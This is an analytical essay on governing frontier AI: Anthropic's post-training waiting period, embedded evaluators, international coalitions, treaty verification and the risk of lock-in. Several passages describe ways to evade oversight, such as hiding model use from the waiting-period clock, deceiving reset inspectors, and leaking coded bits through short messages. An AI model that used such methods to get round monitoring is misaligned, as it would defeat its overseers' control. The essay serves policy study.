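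Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period after the training of each frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security research. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition.

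A company would keep working during the wait, using its previous model. Suppose that model lets it work at a fraction *p* of the speed that the new one allows. A wait of *d* days then costs the company

(1 − *p*) × *d*

days of research for each generation of models. If the previous model is 80% as useful, a 14-day wait costs 2.8 days and a 60-day wait costs 12. If the new model would double the pace of research, the same waits cost 7 and 30 days.

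Suppose a company releases a new generation every four months and is three months ahead of a rival that does not wait. If it observed the 60-day wait, its lead would last two and a half years with the less dramatic improvement, but only a year if each generation doubled the pace. With the 14-day wait, the lead would last more than four years even if the pace doubled each generation. A company could therefore adopt a 14-day wait on its own at little risk, but a 60-day wait would be hardest to sustain when AI was improving fastest.

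*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both versions in the AI Futures Project's model. Its estimates are for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, while Lifland's group looked at earlier milestones.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
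|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates all come from the same model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but none of the estimated delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland still calls the waiting period promising and thinks Anthropic's version is useful practice. He would make it longer, though, and his group prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

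A company could evade the rule in several ways. Because the wait begins when training ends, the company could keep a model officially in training while staff used an unfinished version. It could also improve its models in steps so small that no new version counted as significantly more capable. The exemption for safety work in Anthropic's version is another difficulty, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably often make it more useful too. A company could also have the new model write training material to improve the old one, then do its research with the old one.

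A regulator could close some of these gaps by starting the clock at the first internal use of a model and adding small improvements together. An independent reviewer with access to computer logs could see who used which model and for what. Evasion would still be easier than under a complete halt, because the company's chips and staff would be busy throughout and outsiders would see no change.

The waiting period also differs from the synchronization points described earlier, because it ends on a fixed day whether or not anyone has reviewed the work. Amodei would separately let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Without that power, overseers would have 60 days to learn about a new model but no way to act on what they learned.

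### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators might be able to read those logs. They are outsiders, such as METR staff, who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

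In September, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had started working with them. The evaluators could settle the doubt about the pretraining delay, for example, by seeing what the company had planned before it announced the change. Admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, which helps explain why one would do it alone.

How useful embedded evaluators are depends on what they are allowed to tell the public. Anthropic's redactions limited METR's October assessment, and an embedded evaluator would see far more that a company would prefer to keep private. Evaluators who work with the staff every day may also come to share their outlook, as auditors sometimes do with clients. A company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave, so a legal right to be there would make their position much stronger.

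American lawmakers have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer as of December 4, 2026, and Congress had not passed any of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027.

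Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In June, Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold between the bill's passage and the first limit.

### Too slow, too fast, or only for show

On November 18, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web. The signers included safety researchers, people who want AI to advance faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's delay and waiting period came 12 days after the statement, but Amodei does not present them as a reply.

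Attempts to slow AI research have not satisfied people who want it to stop entirely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a loss of control, a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, without conditions. Häggström is among those who want the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness by doing so.

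A commenter on the delay used numbers to argue against stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping then looks like a bad bet if nobody else would follow. But if a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, Anthropic should stop whenever it has more than a 57% chance of causing one. If Anthropic would win the race only half the time anyway, the threshold drops to 29%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how rivals and governments would react to a company that stopped and on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, neither of which anyone has tested.

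Amodei expects other companies to imitate good behaviour, but gradually. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that a company leading by example has to stay near the front, which encourages others to race too. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets is far too low.

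Critics on the other side suspect that the proposed rules would suit Anthropic. The Patriot Post, a conservative American outlet, asks who would benefit most in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors directly. But making every leading company wait would tend to preserve the existing order among them, which helps whoever is in front. The rules can still be good if they help Anthropic, but Amodei's support for a common speed limit is weaker evidence of his priorities than a sacrifice made alone would be.

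### How much the companies have given up alone

Few of the steps taken so far have been sacrifices in that sense. Available estimates suggest that Anthropic lost a few days of progress from its delay and would lose a few days per generation from its 14-day wait. OpenAI's pauses were longer, but both followed security failures that the company had to fix anyway. Anthropic had also promised to stop alone for as long as safety required, which could have made it lose the lead, but it withdrew that promise. This is roughly what the race models predict for companies a few months apart.

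The evidence is thin, however. It covers two companies over less than a year, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. It also fits other explanations. Anthropic's leaders may have sincerely believed that a longer pause would make the world less safe, and OpenAI may have stopped for only 11 days because that was long enough to repair the fault.

Better evidence could come in January. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it finds that its security still falls short of the standard it set in November, but each further week will be harder to justify to its new shareholders. The evaluators now working inside the company should be able to see whether it met the standard or lowered it.

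## Could a dominant coalition enforce the rules, and who would it answer to?

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A dominant coalition would avoid this by imposing the same rule on everyone, including teams that never agreed to it. Governments would probably have to lead the coalition, because they control borders, courts and armed forces.

If the rule slows every team to a fraction *f* of its full speed, the lead grows in calendar time. A follower who is *L* months behind at full speed then needs *L*/*f* months to reach the leader's current position. If both work at a tenth of full speed, a three-month lead becomes 30 months.

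Followers have less reason to like the arrangement. A country three months behind may hope to catch up soon, but an equal rule would keep it behind for years. The leader might have to offer something in return for the follower's agreement, such as access to the leader's results.

### What a coalition would need

A coalition first needs control of enough hardware. Suppose outsiders hold a share *h* of the computing power that the coalition would use at full speed. If quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, equally skilled outsiders work at √*h* of the coalition's full speed. If the coalition slows to a fraction *f* of its full speed, outsiders gain on it whenever *h* is greater than *f*².

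| Coalition's pace | Outsiders gain if their share of hardware exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half speed | 25% |
| A quarter of full speed | 6.3% |
| A tenth of full speed | 1% |
| Complete stop | 0% |

The more a coalition slows down, the more tightly it has to control everyone else's chips. A head start gives it some leeway. Outsiders with 4% of the hardware who started a year behind would need ten years to catch up with a coalition working at a tenth of its full speed. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A project that needs 10,000 chips can go ahead once it has them, however many the rest of the world owns.

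The coalition must also catch a cheating country before it wins. Under the draft treaty, an accused country has five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty's council calls for an inspection. Those steps take about six days, plus the time to notice the problem and reach a decision. At *k* = 5, that is quick enough to stop the secret project in the earlier examples, which needs ten subjective years. At *k* = 1,000, the project would be over before the inspectors arrived. No diplomatic procedure could move that quickly, so the coalition would have to make sure that nobody owned hardware that fast outside the sites it inspected.

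Finally, members have to gain more by staying than by leaving. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a cheat. If the coalition could confiscate a cheat's chips and leave it with nothing, a 22% chance would be enough. If membership also brought benefits that made complying worth 12% more, the chance needed would fall to 12.5%. Penalties and benefits can therefore make up for weak inspections, but only while members expect the coalition to last.

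### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that some problems require global coordination. He calls the result a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading countries, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself.

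The argument starts with competition among uploaded minds, which might find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language skills and even personal decisions from specialized programs than to do these things themselves. More efficient competitors would gradually crowd out the uploads that kept whole minds. The economy could end up rich, busy and extremely intelligent with nobody conscious left in it. In a milder version, workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because humor, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

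A country could resist by taxing the most ruthless practices and subsidizing people who live in the older way. But unless this also made the country more productive, rivals without such a policy would outgrow it, and the same selection would resume among countries instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before anyone overtook it. Shulman makes the same kind of argument about competition between jurisdictions. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton escapes this selection, because it has no outside competitors.

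Bostrom claims only that there is little reason to be confident that competition won't turn out this way. The remedy may also be broader than the word "singleton" suggests. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure in principle: a world government, strong coordination among many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. If defenders had that advantage, a country that could protect itself cheaply might keep its rules and accept being poorer than its neighbors. Strong coordination among countries overlaps with Bostrom's stable alliance. An alliance that agreed on a few limits and could enforce them everywhere would be enough for the narrower purpose of binding fast research teams.

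### How rivals could inspect each other

Members of such an alliance might not trust one another. A country that lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories and military bases also shows them what to target in an attack. Shulman proposes a way for emulations to inspect such places without bringing secrets back to their own countries.

Each member of the coalition chooses an emulation whose loyalty it has tested. Copies of these emulations form joint inspection teams that work inside every member's territory. The teams run on open-source software, which each government can read, and the software protects them from tampering. All the members can also check the images and sounds that reach the inspectors. Every inspector has a separate way to alert the outside world, so one that discovers a violation can report it without the others' agreement.

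Two further rules protect the host. Inspectors may send only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden codes. The operator also resets the inspectors regularly, which erases their memory of what they have seen. If everything works, the only information that leaves the country is whether it is keeping the treaty.

The limit on messages has to be very strict. If an inspector can choose among 16 standard phrases, each message carries four bits of information. Thirty-six bits are enough to locate any spot on Earth to within about 100 meters, so nine messages could reveal the location of a missile site. If the only choices were "no violation" and "violation", an inspector could send a code only by raising false alarms, which everyone would notice.

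These inspectors could run as fast as the team they were watching. At *k* = 1,000, an inspector that returned to its saved state after each subjective week would last ten calendar minutes. It could check that nobody exceeded a speed cap, but it would have no time to understand a theory that had taken the team decades to develop.

Resets also create a weakness that Shulman does not discuss. A host trying to deceive an inspector could try one trick after another, and each fresh copy would have no memory of the failed attempts. The other members would need a permanent record of what every copy saw, stored where the host could not reach it, but that record would contain the secrets the resets were meant to erase. The host might also tamper with the cameras or the chips, and open-source software cannot prevent that. In a coalition of two, the host's own inspector would have every reason to keep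 quiet, so detection would depend entirely on copies of the other member's inspector.

### What property and contract can do instead

Shulman suggests that these arrangements could grow until they joined many groups of loyal copies into a singleton. Hanson doubts that loyalty extends so far. *Shulman On Superorgs* points out that the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family, and the staff of a firm more closely than the citizens of a nation. Emulations might make sharing values more worthwhile, but that would make organizations only somewhat larger, far short of a single worldwide organization.

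Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains with fewer resources. Farmers who could not grow enough food have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often outcompeted others without being devoted to a common cause. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, so applying it among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

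These tools work well inside a country that has courts and police. But no court can enforce a contract between two governments racing to build the same dangerous machine, and Shulman's inspectors are meant to fill that gap. The inspectors require less agreement than Hanson's criticism suggests. Each one has to stay loyal only to the government that sent it, and only until the next reset, while the governments can still disagree about almost everything. Hanson's objection is much stronger against the last step, where the coalition grows into a single power with common aims.

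Trade and contract would also not solve most of Bostrom's problem, since people can lose what they value by competing through legal bargains. Bostrom adds that powerful competitors might steal from others or capture legislatures, and that individuals tend to underpay for things that benefit everyone. Hanson's reply is therefore a good reason to limit what a coalition does, but some rules would still have to restrict what people may agree to do.

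### Two plans for slowing AI

Emulated inspectors do not exist, so current proposals rely on counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

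The draft would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. Inspectors would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the upper limit, but a thousand hidden ones would need only 23 days and would use too little electricity for satellites to find them reliably.

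The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continues for five more years, a developer could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations with 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level that requires approval. The coalition would interview researchers, place auditors in some organizations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. The chip rules would also cover a team of emulations, and the draft would allow restrictions on research into mapping the brain's wiring.

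The second proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles: slow down AI-driven research, publish how developers train frontier models, let companies in several countries catch up, and make progress reversible if the deal fails. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would move its chips to licensed data centers that the other could audit, until the United States could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

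| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence around 2040 |
| Main limits | Computing per training run, and some kinds of research | Rapid progress through automated AI research |
| Checks | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Mutual audits of data centers, published research |
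| If a country breaks the rules | Sanctions, loss of chips, and sabotage or airstrikes as a last resort | Destruction of chips added since the deal |
| Other countries | No AI chips unless they join, and the same threat of force | Their companies may catch up with the leaders |

Plan A would answer the follower's complaint by giving away the leader's advantage. The draft treaty would also end the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. Neither proposal could achieve perfect control. Under Gan's assumption, a secret project that got all of the missing 1.5% of China's chips would progress at about 12% of the country's full speed, or a year's worth of research every eight years. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing the project.

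Lifland, who helped write Plan A, would accept either proposal and recommends pausing AI research immediately to allow time for negotiations. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused every deal, Lifland would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed them to restart. Political support is uncertain too. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too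 fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

### What happens if the deal collapses

A coalition that slows research while continuing to build data centers creates the conditions for the fastest race yet if its agreement collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while software progress stood still. By Gan's rule, research after a collapse would run ten times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and a hundred times as fast in 2040, when a year's worth of research at the 2030 pace would take less than four days.

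The plan's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would hold kill switches for the chips the other had added since the deal. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's added chips, which would return both to roughly the hardware they had at the start. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats such a breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects.

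*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that mutual vulnerability is not necessarily stable. A country that found a way to protect its own chips could destroy its rival's and win the race. The essay also criticizes the idea of putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, as if the host countries had no say. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all have their own interests, and several make equipment essential to the coalition. They could demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. This leverage weakens the claim that other countries would join easily, but it also means that a fairly small group could cut off the supply of new chips.

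### An arms treaty that held and one that failed

The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Russia took over the Soviet obligations, both sides made the cuts, and the treaty expired in 2009. The two countries watched each other's missiles by satellite, inspected each other's bases and shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Missiles and their launchers are large enough to count. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference against an opponent with thousands, and either country could have answered cheating by rearming.

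North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but secretly made plutonium. Other governments passed intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused. It later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the United Nations then imposed sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences were not enough to make it stop.

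Detection worked in both cases. The treaties differed in how much a small violation was worth and in whether anyone could respond to it. A handful of bombs gave North Korea most of what it wanted, and nobody was willing to use enough force to prevent them. AI chips can be counted, as START's missiles could, at least while developers need thousands of them. But if one hidden project could produce an AI that outclassed everyone else's, a violator could gain as much from cheating as North Korea did. That is why the draft treaty includes an explicit threat of force, which most treaties leave unsaid. It is uncertain whether governments would carry out that threat against a nuclear power, and two of the most likely violators would be the coalition's leaders.

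Rivals also bargain hard over inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests centered on how many on-site inspections each country would allow per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that permitted underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Scher and colleagues' draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country.

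### Who would the coalition answer to?

A coalition able to stop any research team on Earth would be hard for anyone else to restrain. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, would set policy, control the budget and appoint the head of the technical staff. All its decisions would need both countries' consent. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

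Under Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable to those who can question it and impose consequences on it. American voters could remove their own government. Chinese citizens have no comparable power, and people in other countries could do little to either government. Their countries could not escape the coalition's rules by leaving, because a country that withdrew would have to give up its AI chips and would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The coalition needs such terms to hold together, but they deprive weak members of one of their few forms of pressure, the threat to leave.

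Mutual consent also protects the two leading countries from each other's inspectors. A surprise inspection needs the approval of the whole council, so either country could veto one on its own soil. Each would keep its own intelligence service and might well know about a violation that the council refused to investigate. That country would then have to decide alone whether to act.

Plan A leaves more undecided. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make all computing visible to governments but contains no procedure for making decisions. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the plan replied that nations would have to muddle through case by case, and that this would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but case-by-case decisions tend to favor whoever is strongest at the time.

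### Fast enforcers

A coalition that allowed teams to run at *k* = 1,000 would need enforcers who could keep up with them. The enforcers would be another accelerated team, with the added power to shut down or attack laboratories. In an emergency, the draft treaty lets the head of its technical staff change some limits immediately, for up to 30 days before the council must agree. For enforcers at *k* = 1,000, those 30 days would last 82 years, and the conferences held every three years would be 3,000 years apart.

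A faster group assigned to watch the enforcers would itself need watching. But a dominant coalition controls the hardware, so unlike competing teams, it could keep everyone slow enough for ordinary people to do the enforcing. At *k* = 5, the emergency power would last five subjective months. No member would lose its position by accepting the cap, and the public would not have to trust a police force too fast for it to follow.

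The exception is a hidden team that ignores the cap. The coalition might want to keep a few fast inspectors in reserve for that case. They would be allowed to halt suspicious machines but not restart them, and only until slower officials could take over. Governments have a poor record of giving back emergency powers, so the reserve would be safer if several countries had to authorize its chips each time it ran.

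### Could a bad coalition last forever?

Tyrannies have usually needed the cooperation of many people. Rulers die, officials change their minds, soldiers refuse to fire, and foreign rivals help the opposition. A worldwide coalition staffed by emulations could remove all these checks. Shulman describes how a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person and reset them regularly. There might be a separate copy watching each resident. The same system could protect a liberal constitution or support what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

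*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), argues that advanced AI would make very long-lasting institutions technically possible. Computers can store a detailed record of an institution's values and correct errors in the copies. AI systems could then apply those values to new situations, and other AI systems could check them for drift. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years or longer.

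The argument concerns what would be possible, and the conditions are demanding. An institution would have to describe its aims well enough to cover circumstances nobody had imagined. Identical officials would share blind spots, and organizations often decay from within as rules pile up and nobody dares to change them. Without rivals to replace it, a decaying institution might decline for a long time. Existing treaties are much more fragile. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban medium-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew 32 years later, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty.

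Bostrom, who makes the case for a singleton, also warns that it could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. He later wrote in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The case for accepting this danger depends on what would happen otherwise. Scher and colleagues argue that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power than their treaty. But this comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which they think unlikely with present methods. If they are right, the main alternative to the treaty is extinction, and the treaty's risk of tyranny might be worth taking. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or fairly safe would see much less reason to create such a dangerous new power.

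### Limits on the coalition's power

The draft treaty allows force only to prevent superintelligence. A country that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The council would review each attack afterwards. But if the attacker sat on the council, it could veto any finding against itself, so the review would need judges from outside the council.

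Publishing research, as Plan A proposes, would help outsiders notice when a government or company was gathering too much power, but it would also make dangerous methods easier to copy. Whistleblowers could expose abuses that publication missed, and the draft offers them asylum in other member countries. Asylum works only while there are other countries to flee to, which is a good reason to prefer a coalition of separate states to a single world government.

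A time limit could keep the restrictions from becoming permanent. The draft has no end date and requires both leaders to agree before anyone relaxes it, so one of them could keep the restrictions in place long after the danger had passed. If the coalition's authority expired every few years unless members renewed it, each renewal would be a chance to demand changes. But an approaching deadline might tempt members to prepare for a race. Chips that need permission to run would reduce that temptation, because everyone's most powerful machines would stop when the agreement lapsed. A member could then refuse to renew to extract concessions, but its own machines would stop too.
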